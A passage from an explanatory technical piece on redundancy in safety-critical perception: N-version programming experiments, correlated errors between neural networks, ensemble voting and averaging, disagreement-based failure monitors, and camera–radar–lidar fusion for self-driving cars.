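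Aircraft makers disagree about whether different designs are worth the effort. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used separately developed flight software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against separate development for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps prevent mistakes in the requirements. Testing can also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs' failures more similar. The same could happen to networks if developers correct them all using the same difficult images.

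### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested directly whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the experimenters ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

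The programs were reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.0007, and six never failed. However, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers made the same mistake. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the point used as the corner of the angle can be either at the end or in the middle. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which is the idea behind Eckhardt and Lee's model.

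Voting still helped considerably, cutting the average failure rate from 0.0007 for single programs to about 0.00004 for majority votes across all possible groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for majority votes would have been about 0.000001. Reliability also varied widely between groups, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

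### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics considered the task too small and the testing inadequate, and argued that a more rigorous development process would have eliminated most of the faults. They cited a UCLA experiment with six programs in which identical faults were rare.

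Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also objected that the six-program study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a lack of identical faults doesn't show that the programs fail independently.

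A later NASA experiment is better evidence than either side's arguments about method. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* used 20 programs from four universities, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. According to Knight and Leveson, it used a development method closely related to UCLA's and again found that failures were not independent. Single programs failed at an average rate of 0.006 and groups of three at 0.0002. If the programs had been equally reliable and had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.0001. Shared errors therefore raised the failure rate much less than in the first experiment, which suggests that their effect varies greatly between projects.

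Another objection was to how Knight and Leveson defined failure. They counted a failure whenever most of the programs were wrong, but Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that returns no result has also failed. The appropriate definition depends on what the system can do when its components disagree. A car that can slow down when its classifiers disagree benefits from errors that differ, but an interceptor that has to launch within seconds may not.

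The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program because language models have made them much cheaper to write. Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to these versions too. If the same parts of a specification are difficult for a language model each time, its programs are likely to fail together.

### Measuring shared errors between networks

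A developer can check whether two vision networks make errors on the same images by running both on a labelled test set. How often the networks agree is a misleading measure, because accurate networks agree on most images even if their errors are unrelated. If two networks are each right on 99% of images and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 98%.

Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans by measuring error consistency*, correct for this chance agreement. Let c_obs be the share of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong. Let c_exp be the share expected if their errors were independent. Error consistency is then

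κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Error consistency is 0 if two networks fail together as often as chance predicts, negative if they do so less often, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same images. Suppose two networks are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and both are wrong on 60 of them. Both are right on 860, so the share of images on which they are both right or both wrong, c_obs, is 0.92. If their errors were independent, we would expect 10 shared errors and 810 images that both label correctly, so the expected share, c_exp, is 0.82. Error consistency is (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp) = 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56.

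The measure doesn't record whether two networks that were both wrong gave the same wrong label, so a developer who wants to know how often a vote would return a wrong answer has to count matching wrong labels separately.

When two networks have the same error rate p, error consistency equals the Pearson correlation between their errors, ρ. For small p, the joint failure rate is then

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

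The rarer the errors, the less correlation it takes to undermine redundancy. In the example with easy and hard scenes, the correlation is only 0.09, but the detectors fail together 83 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic measured much higher correlations in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021). They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or the objects in CIFAR-10. Using different architectures or different methods of setting the starting weights barely changed the correlation. Training the two networks on separate images lowered it from 0.71 to about 0.58 for letters and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for CIFAR-10, but also lowered average accuracy.

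The correlation also depended on confidence. It was 0.99 or 1 on the eighth of images where the networks were most confident, and between 0.23 and 0.45 where they were least confident. The networks probably made few confident errors, so the higher figure may be imprecise. If it is accurate, a second network is least likely to catch the errors that get past a confidence threshold.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to make the errors less correlated by adding a training penalty whenever one network favoured the other's wrong answer. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation for letters to about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but reduced the individual networks' average accuracy from 91% to 72%. More disagreement therefore does not necessarily make an ensemble better, since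 its members may be making more errors.

In another test, each of five networks saw three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as a rough substitute for different sensors. The average correlation was only about 0.25. However, the images were tiny, the networks were simple and had high error rates, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results don't directly apply to cameras, radar and lidar.

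### Can redundancy shorten road tests?

Gottschalk and colleagues mainly asked whether redundancy could make it practical to prove that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. They estimate that average human drivers in Germany cause at most one death per 250 million kilometres. In their most lenient case, the car must be ten times safer, and perception errors may cause half of the remaining deaths. This allows one fatal perception error per 5 billion kilometres. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this limit would take about 15 billion kilometres without such an error.

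The developer would have to label 1.5 trillion images at one image every ten metres. Gottschalk and colleagues put the cost at €1.16 trillion or more, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Several of their assumptions are rough guesses, but even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the test would hardly be practical.

Suppose the car has two perception systems and a fatal error requires both to fail. If the failures are independent, each system can fail as often as once in about 70,000 kilometres, because the square of that rate is one in 5 billion. Testing each system separately then takes about 260,000 kilometres. The table shows how correlation changes the result. The rows for 0.25 and 0.6 apply the same method to correlations close to those measured between networks.

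| Correlation between failures | Permitted failures of each system | Total test distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 70,000 km | 520,000 km |
| 0.01 | 1 in 50 million km | 370 million km |
| 0.25 | 1 in 1.25 billion km | 9 billion km |
| 0.6 | 1 in 3 billion km | 22 billion km |

A correlation of 0.01 makes the test about 700 times longer. At 0.6, testing the two systems separately requires more than the 15 billion kilometres needed to test them together. The last two rows apply correlations from small pictures to kilometres of driving, so their distances are only illustrative.

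Redundancy can make the car safer even when it doesn't make its safety easier to prove. If two systems' failures have a correlation of 0.6, both fail together about 40% less often than a single system would fail. That would be a worthwhile reduction in deaths, but far smaller than the developer would claim by multiplying the two failure rates.

The developer also has to prove that the correlation is low, no higher than about 0.000014 to justify the short test in the first row. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, even if the true correlation is zero. Butler and Finelli likewise conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the failure rates life-critical systems require, experiments cannot justify assuming that conventional programs fail independently.

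## Voting across an ensemble of networks

In an ensemble, several trained models process the same input and the system combines their outputs. A vote can correct an error that only a minority of the models make. Disagreement among the models can also serve as a warning, even when the system can't tell which of them is right. Correcting labels and raising warnings call for different ways of combining the outputs.

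### Ways to combine the outputs

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) compares several rules for combining the outputs of three networks. A majority vote returns the label that more than half of the networks chose, or nothing if no label has a majority. Averaging adds up the networks' probabilities for each class and picks the class with the highest total. A developer can also give some networks more weight than others, or require all of them to agree before the system returns a label.

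Weighted averaging is also called linear opinion pooling, a term from research on combining expert judgments. Geometric pooling instead raises each network's probability for a class to the power of that network's weight, multiplies the results across networks, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across classes.

Suppose three networks give an object pedestrian probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.90, and "bag" is the only other class.

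| Rule | Pedestrian probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | bag |
| Unanimity | – | none |
| Plain average | 0.57 | pedestrian |
| Weighted average (weights 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10) | 0.45 | bag |
| Geometric pooling, equal weights | 0.61 | pedestrian |

The last three rules don't all give the same label, but with the costs from the bag example they all lead to the same action. Each gives a pedestrian probability between 1/996 and 9/14, so the car should slow down. If the software passes on only the majority label, the car continues instead.

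Averaging also preserves a warning from a single network. If two networks assign a pedestrian probability of 0.00001 and the third assigns 0.3, the average is 0.1 and the car slows down. Geometric pooling gives 0.00035 and the car continues, because one network's output can almost override the others when it is very close to 0 or 1.

When three networks vote and each has a weight below one half, any two outweigh the third. The weighted vote therefore differs from a majority vote only when all three choose different labels. In that case the network with the largest weight decides, whereas a majority vote gives no label. Gao and colleagues present the missing label as a drawback of majority voting, but it may be an advantage for a car that can slow down.

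Combining object detectors requires an extra first step, matching the detections that refer to the same object. Boschmann, Bakhshande and Söffker (2023), in *Complementary object detection*, combined four detectors that all used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They converted each detector's score into a probability and, when a detector reported nothing, used its usual miss rate at that distance. The best combination raised average precision, a summary of detection quality, from 83.2% to 86.2% for cars but only from 84.4% to 84.6% for pedestrians, perhaps because detections of small objects are harder to match. The rules for combining the probabilities performed about equally well. The experiment didn't consider wrong class labels, so it provides little evidence about pedestrians mistaken for bags.

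### Why averaging helps

Averaging the networks' probabilities guarantees a loss no higher than the members' average loss, which voting does not. This holds for the standard loss, −log p, because its curve bends upwards. For example, if one network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. Their average probability is 0.5, which has a loss of only 0.69. The averaged probability can still have a higher loss than the best member, as it does here.

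Averaging also makes the system less confident. The ensemble's top probability cannot be higher than the average of the members' top probabilities, and it is lower whenever the members' top classes differ. This tends to improve calibration when the members are overconfident, but if they are well calibrated, averaging could make the ensemble underconfident.

### Where the differences come from

Neither rule would help if the networks were identical. In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida (2019) lists several ways to make models differ, including different training data, learning algorithms and network architectures. Developers can also train the networks for different goals, such as not mistaking one particular class for another.

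In deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017, the networks differ for a simpler reason. The developer trains the same architecture several times on the same images, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averages their predicted probabilities. Training can end at many sets of weights that fit the training images about equally well, so networks with different starting weights may agree on familiar images but respond differently to unfamiliar ones.

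This approach lets every member learn from all the data. Bagging, an older method, trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct images in a large training set. The members may differ more, but each is likely to be less accurate. However, the correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues measured show that random starting weights do not make errors independent.

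Deep ensembles became a standard method partly because of tests on degraded images. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared them with several other ways of estimating uncertainty on increasingly corrupted photographs. Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method, but ensembles performed best overall. A handful of networks provided most of the benefit. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but lost much of its advantage on corrupted ones, as it later did in the satellite experiments.

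### When the best network beats the vote

Machida trained three types of model to read handwritten digits. The best, a neural network, labelled 98.91% of the test digits correctly. At least one of the three models was right on 99.34% of the digits. With three neural networks of different architectures instead, at least one was right on 99.71%.

These higher figures are the limit for a rule that always picks the right label when any member offers it. No system has such a rule, so the figures don't show how accurate a vote would be. Machida found that a majority vote among three models did not always beat the best of them.

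A vote among three models of unequal accuracy corrects the best model's errors when both of the others are right, but fails when the best model is right and both of the others are wrong. The vote is therefore better than the best model alone only if the corrections outnumber the new failures.

Suppose the best of three networks misclassifies 100 of 10,000 images, and the other two are both right on 30 of those. If the other two are both wrong on 100 images that the best network got right, the vote fails on 100 − 30 + 100 = 170 images. Before adding weaker networks to a strong one, a developer can use a labelled test set to count the errors that voting would correct and those it would introduce.

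Different models also agree less often on the right answer, so a unanimity rule has lower coverage, and many of the labels it withholds may be correct. Machida still considers different models mainly useful for detecting errors, especially in tasks such as recognising stop signs, where the extra rejections may be worth it.

### Giving more weight to dangerous mistakes

An ordinary vote treats all errors alike. Gao and colleagues instead multiply the probability of each error by its severity, so reading a 20 km/h limit as 70 counts much more than confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing. Networks with a lower total risk get more weight in the average. In their tests with three well-known architectures, this method improved accuracy and reduced severe errors. They also asked ChatGPT to choose the weights, but the results were worse.

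A single weight per network can't reflect that one network is good at recognising pedestrians and another at bicycles. Alpizar Santana and colleagues therefore give each network a separate weight for every class. Their ensembles combine ordinary networks with specialists, the networks they had trained with extra penalties. They use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, to choose the members and weights. The aims are to maximise F1 and minimise residual risk, the total amount by which the risk ratings exceed an acceptable level.

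The short paper on this method reports that combining ten networks reduced the residual risk on CIFAR-10 from 4.84 to 0.23. *Risk-Aware Neural Network Ensembles*, a doctoral thesis (Alpizar Santana, 2022), shows that this result comes from the images used to build the ensemble. The table compares it with results on new images, including speed-limit signs from a German collection, for which the residual risk was 9.41 before the networks were combined.

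| Networks in ensemble | CIFAR-10, while building | CIFAR-10, new images | Signs, while building | Signs, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 3.61 | 1.45 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 2.51 | 0.80 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 2.30 | 0.70 | 1.10 |

On new images, the ten-network ensemble reduced the residual risk by about half for CIFAR-10, not by 95%. It reduced the risk for signs by 88%, although the new sign images were shifted and rotated versions of only 800 photographs. In the short paper, Alpizar Santana and colleagues compare the ensembles only with single networks, so some of the improvement may come from combining any ten networks, rather than from the specialists or the search.

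A lower total can also hide remaining dangerous errors. In the sign experiment, the rating for the worst risk, reading a 60 km/h limit as 80, fell from 4.74 to 2.89 but stayed above the acceptable level of 2. For CIFAR-10, the risk of labelling a dog as a deer rose slightly, from 3.71 to 3.75. Alpizar Santana compares the effect to pressing down some springs in a mattress, which makes others come up.

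Replacing one type of error with another can still be worthwhile if the new errors are less dangerous. Specialists that were penalised for reading 60 as 80 more often read 80 as 60 instead. On the thesis's severity scale from 0 to 4, reading 60 as 80 scores 3 and reading 80 as 60 scores 1, since a car that drives too slowly is usually less dangerous than one that speeds.

### Passing difficult images to another network

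Networks can also be used in sequence instead of voting. Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, built a cascade of three networks for reading German traffic signs. Before each network, a gatekeeper network estimates whether that network will classify the image correctly. If the estimate is above 0.9, the system uses that network's label. Otherwise, it passes the image to the next network, or gives no label if there are none left. The later networks train on the images that earlier gatekeepers rejected.

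The table separates the effect of the first gatekeeper from that of the two extra networks, using the published counts for 12,630 test images. All figures except selective risk are shares of all images.

| System | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no rejection | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| One network with gatekeeper | 52.7% | 5.5% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
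| Full cascade | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% | 11.0% |

The first gatekeeper produced the whole reduction in wrong labels. The two extra networks then labelled another 1,739 images, 303 of them wrongly, which raised coverage from 58% to 72% but also slightly increased selective risk. Most of the rejections were justified, because the last network would have labelled only 412 of the 3,533 withheld images correctly.

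The first network was very weak, which left a lot of room for improvement. The ordinary networks in Alpizar Santana's sign experiment had an average F1 of 0.98, although they only had to distinguish eight classes instead of 43. The cascade's results don't show how much it would improve a network that good.

### Disagreement as a warning

An average probability of 0.5 can mean that every network outputs a value near 0.5, or that some networks output high values and others low ones. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, distinguishes these cases. For two classes, it ranges from 0, when a network assigns all the probability to one class, to 1 bit, when it assigns equal probability to both. The disagreement between networks is the entropy of their averaged probabilities minus the average of their individual entropies.

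| Pedestrian probabilities | Average | Entropy of the average | Members' average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

If 0.5 is accurate in both cases, the car should respond to them in the same way. High disagreement among the networks is a reason to doubt its accuracy, because the training data evidently did not determine the answer.

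Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested disagreement between networks as a warning in simulated driving. The networks predicted steering angles, not classes, so the researchers measured disagreement as the variance of the angles. They set an alarm threshold from normal driving in sunshine, much as SelfOracle sets its threshold from reconstruction errors.

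The test used more than 70 existing simulations with 265 failures, mostly cars leaving the road. Some failures happened in extreme weather or darkness and some in milder rain, fog or snow. Others happened in sunshine because the experimenters had deliberately used badly trained driving networks. The monitors had to raise an alarm one, two or three seconds before each failure.

The table gives averages over all conditions and warning times. Recall is the share of failures that a monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. F3 combines them as 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall), which gives recall much more weight. Dropout runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off. ThirdEye is an earlier monitor that uses maps of the image regions that most influence the driving network.

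| Monitor | Recall | Precision | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 90% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 96% | 79% | 92% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 76% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 75% |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 66% |

Grewal and colleagues report that their approach detected 6–15% more failures than the two older monitors. This appears to refer to the difference in recall, which is 6 percentage points over ThirdEye and 15 over SelfOracle. The ensemble of 50 networks achieved the F3 score of 94%, though an ensemble of five came close.

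In extreme weather, the ensembles of five and ten networks predicted every failure, but only 42% of their alarms were correct. This contradicts the abstract's claim that even small ensembles detected most failures without false alarms. SelfOracle had a precision of 72% and a recall of 95% in the same conditions, which gave it an F3 of 92%, compared with 87% for the small ensembles. An autoencoder like SelfOracle's may be good enough when the whole image looks unfamiliar.

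The ensembles had a much larger advantage when the driving network was faulty and the weather was good. An ensemble of five networks predicted 92% of these failures, compared with 57% for SelfOracle, which has little to detect when the road looks normal. Averaged over all conditions, the ensemble of 50 networks predicted 100% of failures one second ahead and 84% three seconds ahead.

These scores may be somewhat optimistic, because Grewal and colleagues report each monitor at the alarm threshold that worked best for it in the test. The experiment used only one driving network design, one simulator and one speed, 30 miles per hour. The drives were recorded beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether an alarm would have prevented a crash.

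It also does not show that disagreement between networks would reveal when a pedestrian has been labelled as a bag. At least one network would have to give a different output, and the networks that Gottschalk and colleagues tested tended to make the same errors with high confidence.

### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one member. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe and colleagues argued that a single larger network can provide the same benefits. They found that an ensemble's performance on shifted data was largely predictable from its accuracy on familiar data. A larger network that matched this accuracy did about as well on the shifted data. Disagreement between the members did little to improve the uncertainty estimates.

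If Abe and colleagues are right, an ensemble is one way to improve accuracy, not a separate safeguard. They accept that it is a practical one. A developer can train the members separately and add more later, but has to train a larger network again from the beginning. A larger network may also do worse if there is too little data.

Tabbara and Sibai (2024), in *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters*, provide some evidence for this last point. Using data from simulated accidents, they trained small networks to judge whether a driving action would lead to a collision. Each network took its description of the camera images from one of two large pretrained vision models, CLIP or VC1, which they left unchanged. The table shows how often different systems judged safe and unsafe actions correctly.

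| System | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Average single network on VC1 | 75.7% | 71.1% |
| Vote of five such networks | 77.1% | 73.1% |
| Deeper single network on VC1 | 88.8% | 50.5% |
| Vote of 30 networks, both vision models | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Plain average of the same 30 | 90.5% | 53.5% |

The deeper network had about eight times as many weights as a small one but missed almost half of the unsafe actions. Tabbara and Sibai suspect it fitted the limited training data too closely. However, it was better on safe actions, so a stricter threshold would have narrowed the gap. The experimenters did not compare the systems at the same false-alarm rate.

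Voting across five networks gained only one or two points over the average member. The larger gain came from mixing both vision models and three training methods, whereas an ordinary deep ensemble varies only the random starting weights. Networks that use the same frozen vision model share its blind spots. If CLIP gives a pedestrian and a bag nearly the same description, voting among networks built on CLIP cannot separate them.

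Voting and averaging gave very different results for the same 30 networks, probably because the networks' outputs were not probabilities on a common scale, so a few networks with large outputs could dominate the average. Averaging is therefore a good default for calibrated probabilities but not for arbitrary scores.

The argument by Abe and colleagues also applies less well to steering, because a network that outputs only an angle gives no measure of its confidence, however large it is. An ensemble provides a warning signal without changing the network's design. Grewal and colleagues did not test a larger network that also predicts its own uncertainty, so it is unclear whether an ensemble is the best source of that signal.

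### Computing cost

Running N networks takes about N times the computation of one, although a system can run them in parallel if it has the hardware. In the driving test, five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and 50 took 17.7, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. But these networks were only 4.7 megabytes each, and ensembles of the much larger models used for object detection would need far more computation. Building an ensemble can also be slow. The genetic search for ten CIFAR-10 networks took about 13 hours, not counting the time to train the candidates.

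An ensemble takes less computation if its networks share a frozen vision model, because the system runs the shared part only once per image. The system can also save time by running the full ensemble only when two small networks disagree. When Tabbara and Sibai tried this with two networks of similar ability, the system needed the ensemble for only 22% of decisions. This method caught 75.8% of unsafe actions, about five percentage points fewer than the full ensemble, because two networks can give the same wrong answer.

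### Attacks on ensembles

If an attacker alters an image so that one network misclassifies it, other networks often misclassify it too, even if they have different architectures. Networks trained on similar images tend to rely on similar patterns, so they can share a weakness, and an attack that exploits it causes a common-cause failure.

Gao and colleagues found that their three-network system withstood two standard attack methods better than single networks did. Neither method was designed to defeat a vote, so this result is only weak evidence that the system would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. Such an attacker can treat the ensemble as one large classifier and search for an image that deceives enough of the networks to change the majority vote.

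Requiring all the networks to agree makes a wrong label harder to obtain, but an attacker may be able to stop the system from giving any label by deceiving a single network. This requirement is a reject option, so the doubts that Tramèr's proof raises about detecting altered images also apply to it.

In 2017, He and colleagues tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. The combinations included a group of specialist networks and a set of separate detectors for altered images. Adaptive attackers defeated every combination, using small changes to get a single image past all of its defences even though these had different designs.

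A more recent defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), combines predictions from several layers of one network and from noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. The paper reported high robustness without the usual training on altered images. Later that year, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr showed that the defence's randomness and its method of combining predictions had mainly made it harder for standard attacks to find an alteration that causes a misclassification. When they adapted the attacks to the defence, it lost much of its claimed robustness.

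## Combining cameras, radar and lidar

The networks in an ensemble usually process the same camera image, so darkness or glare can cause errors in all of them at once. Sensor fusion adds measurements that don't depend on that image. Most developers of self-driving cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which work on different physical principles and so tend to fail in different conditions. The benefit depends on how the system handles conflicting measurements and how often one condition impairs several sensors at once.

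### What each sensor measures

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means that the object is 30 metres away, because light travels about 60 metres in that time. Radar does the same with radio waves, and the change in the frequency of the echo also reveals how fast the object is approaching. A single camera doesn't measure distance, but two cameras side by side (a stereo pair) can calculate it from how far an object shifts between their images:

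distance = f × B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, a shift of 10 pixels gives a distance of 30 metres, and a one-pixel error changes the result by about 3 metres.

| Sensor | Provides | Lacks | Typical causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, texture, text, fine detail | Direct measurement of distance | Darkness, low sun, fog, mud on the lens |
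| Radar | Distance and approach speed | Fine detail, precise shape | Irrelevant metal objects |
| Lidar | Distance and three-dimensional shape | Colour | Fog, heavy rain, snow |
| Thermal camera | Heat given off by people and objects | Colour, text | Hot surroundings |

The first three rows largely follow *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers. The paper also lists price as an advantage of cameras.

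Radar could help tell a plastic bag from a pedestrian, because thin plastic lets most radio waves through and a human body reflects many of them. But a child half hidden by a parked car may also produce a weak echo, so a weak echo doesn't prove that the object is a bag. Lidar helps less because it measures the bag as a solid object. An extra sensor also doesn't guarantee the right label. In the Tempe crash, radar detected the woman well before impact, but the system still mislabelled her.

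### Raw data, features or finished detections

A system can merge the measurements before it detects anything. For example, it can project each lidar point into the camera image, attach that pixel's colour, and give the coloured points to one network. This keeps the most information but requires precise alignment. If the camera points one degree away from the direction set in the software, colours at 50 metres are misplaced by almost 0.9 metres, more than the width of a person. If one sensor fails, the combined input becomes abnormal, and the system has no separate detections from the working sensor to fall back on.

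In feature fusion, a neural network has separate first layers for each sensor. These turn the sensor's measurements into learned features, often arranged on an overhead map of the surroundings. Later layers combine these features. Training determines how much each sensor counts, including when the sensors disagree. A developer can't easily predict the network's output for a kind of disagreement that was rare or absent in the training data.

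In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and the system combines the resulting lists of objects. This makes disagreements between sensors explicit. If the camera detects a pedestrian and the lidar detects nothing, the software can apply a rule that an engineer has chosen and tested.

Late fusion can also discard useful evidence. Suppose an object has a 1% chance of being a pedestrian before any measurement, and the camera and the radar each raise this, on its own, to a calibrated 40%. With a threshold of 50%, neither detector reports a pedestrian. Each measurement has raised the odds from 1:99 to 2:3, a factor of 66. If the two measurements are independent for any given type of object, together they raise the odds to 66 × 66 / 99, or 44 to 1, a probability of 98%. A system avoids this loss if its detectors pass on probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

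### Either sensor or both

Suppose sensor A misses 2% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm for 1% of bags, while sensor B misses 5% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm for 2% of bags. Assume their errors are independent. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses 0.1% of pedestrians (0.02 × 0.05) and brakes for about 3% of bags (1 − 0.99 × 0.98). If both sensors must agree, it misses 6.9% of pedestrians (1 − 0.98 × 0.95) and brakes for 0.02% of bags (0.01 × 0.02).

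The last column applies the costs from the bag example to 10 pedestrians and 990 bags, with hard braking after every alarm.

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2% | 1% | 299 |
| B alone | 5% | 2% | 698 |
| Either may trigger | 0.1% | 2.98% | 305 |
| Both must agree | 6.9% | 0.02% | 692 |

Braking hard whenever either sensor raises an alarm cuts misses to a twentieth of those with A alone, but the total cost is slightly higher because the car brakes hard for so many more bags. The total cost is much lower, about 45, if the car brakes hard when both sensors raise an alarm and slows down when only one does.

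These results assume that A and B miss pedestrians independently. If B misses half of the pedestrians that A misses, the joint miss rate is 1% instead of 0.1%, and the graded response costs about 134, which is still less than half the cost of using A alone.

False alarms become more of a problem with three sensors. At a trade show in 2025, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, considered a car whose camera, radar and lidar can each trigger braking on their own. This triples the probability of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*.

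### Two systems that can each drive alone

Mobileye has developed one test fleet that drives with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) contrasts this approach with ordinary fusion, which combines data from several sensors into a single model of the surroundings. Shashua compares the two systems to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment.

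Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, puts numbers on the idea. Together with Mobileye's other documents, his argument has four premises:

1. Each system detects everything relevant to safety and could drive the car by itself.
2. Each system has a dangerous failure no more than once in 10,000 hours of driving, and testing can confirm this.
3. The failures are independent, so the probability of a joint failure is the product of the separate ones.
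4. The car is in danger only when both systems fail at the same time.

By this reasoning, the car has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, hours. Mobileye's target is one in 10 million hours. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* claims that the company therefore needs only tens of thousands of hours of data to validate each system, while a car with ordinary fusion would need hundreds of millions of hours after every software update.

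The first premise is hard to satisfy. For example, a radar and lidar system can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so it needs that information from another source, and any source that the systems share could make them fail together. The second premise is the easiest to test. A fleet of 100 cars accumulates 10,000 hours when each car drives for 100 hours, although 95% confidence would require three times as much driving without a failure.

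Weast says the combined car would be 10,000 times safer than a human driver. But he also says human drivers have one injury crash in 50,000 hours, which would make the car only 2,000 times safer. By the same figure, each system alone would be five times worse than a human.

The product in the third premise also leaves out how long failures last. If each system fails λ times an hour and each failure lasts τ hours, independent failures overlap about 2λ²τ times an hour. Weast's average of 100 million hours between overlaps is correct if failures last half an hour. If they last one second, the average rises to about 180 billion hours. If they last ten hours, as a failure might when a sensor stays dirty until someone cleans it, the average falls to 5 million hours, below Mobileye's target.

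The fourth premise implies that either system may trigger the brakes. Weast accepts the extra false alarms, arguing that unnecessary braking makes the ride uncomfortable but causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors consider a phantom obstacle potentially dangerous if the car brakes hard at speed with another car behind it. With only two systems, the car also can't determine whether one has missed an obstacle or the other has detected one that isn't there.

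### A third system to settle disagreements

The 2017 paper avoids this deadlock with three systems, which vote on whether a situation is dangerous. It also replaces full independence with a weaker condition. For any two systems,

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails),

where c = 1 covers full independence. A wrong majority requires at least two systems to be wrong. There are three possible pairs, so if each system misses a danger with probability p or less, the vote misses it with probability 3cp² or less. The same limit applies to phantom dangers, which gives a total of 6cp².

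The goal is one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours. The table shows how reliable each system must be to reach it, for different values of c.

| c | Hours between failures of each system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77,000 |
| 10 | 245,000 |
| 100 | 775,000 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 million |

Moderate dependence between the systems is tolerable. If pairs of systems fail together 100 times as often as chance predicts (c = 100), each system has to be only ten times more reliable than with full independence. But c can be very large when failures are rare. A correlation of just 0.01 corresponds to a c of about 600,000, and each system would then need to average 60 million hours between failures. Testing the systems separately doesn't measure c.

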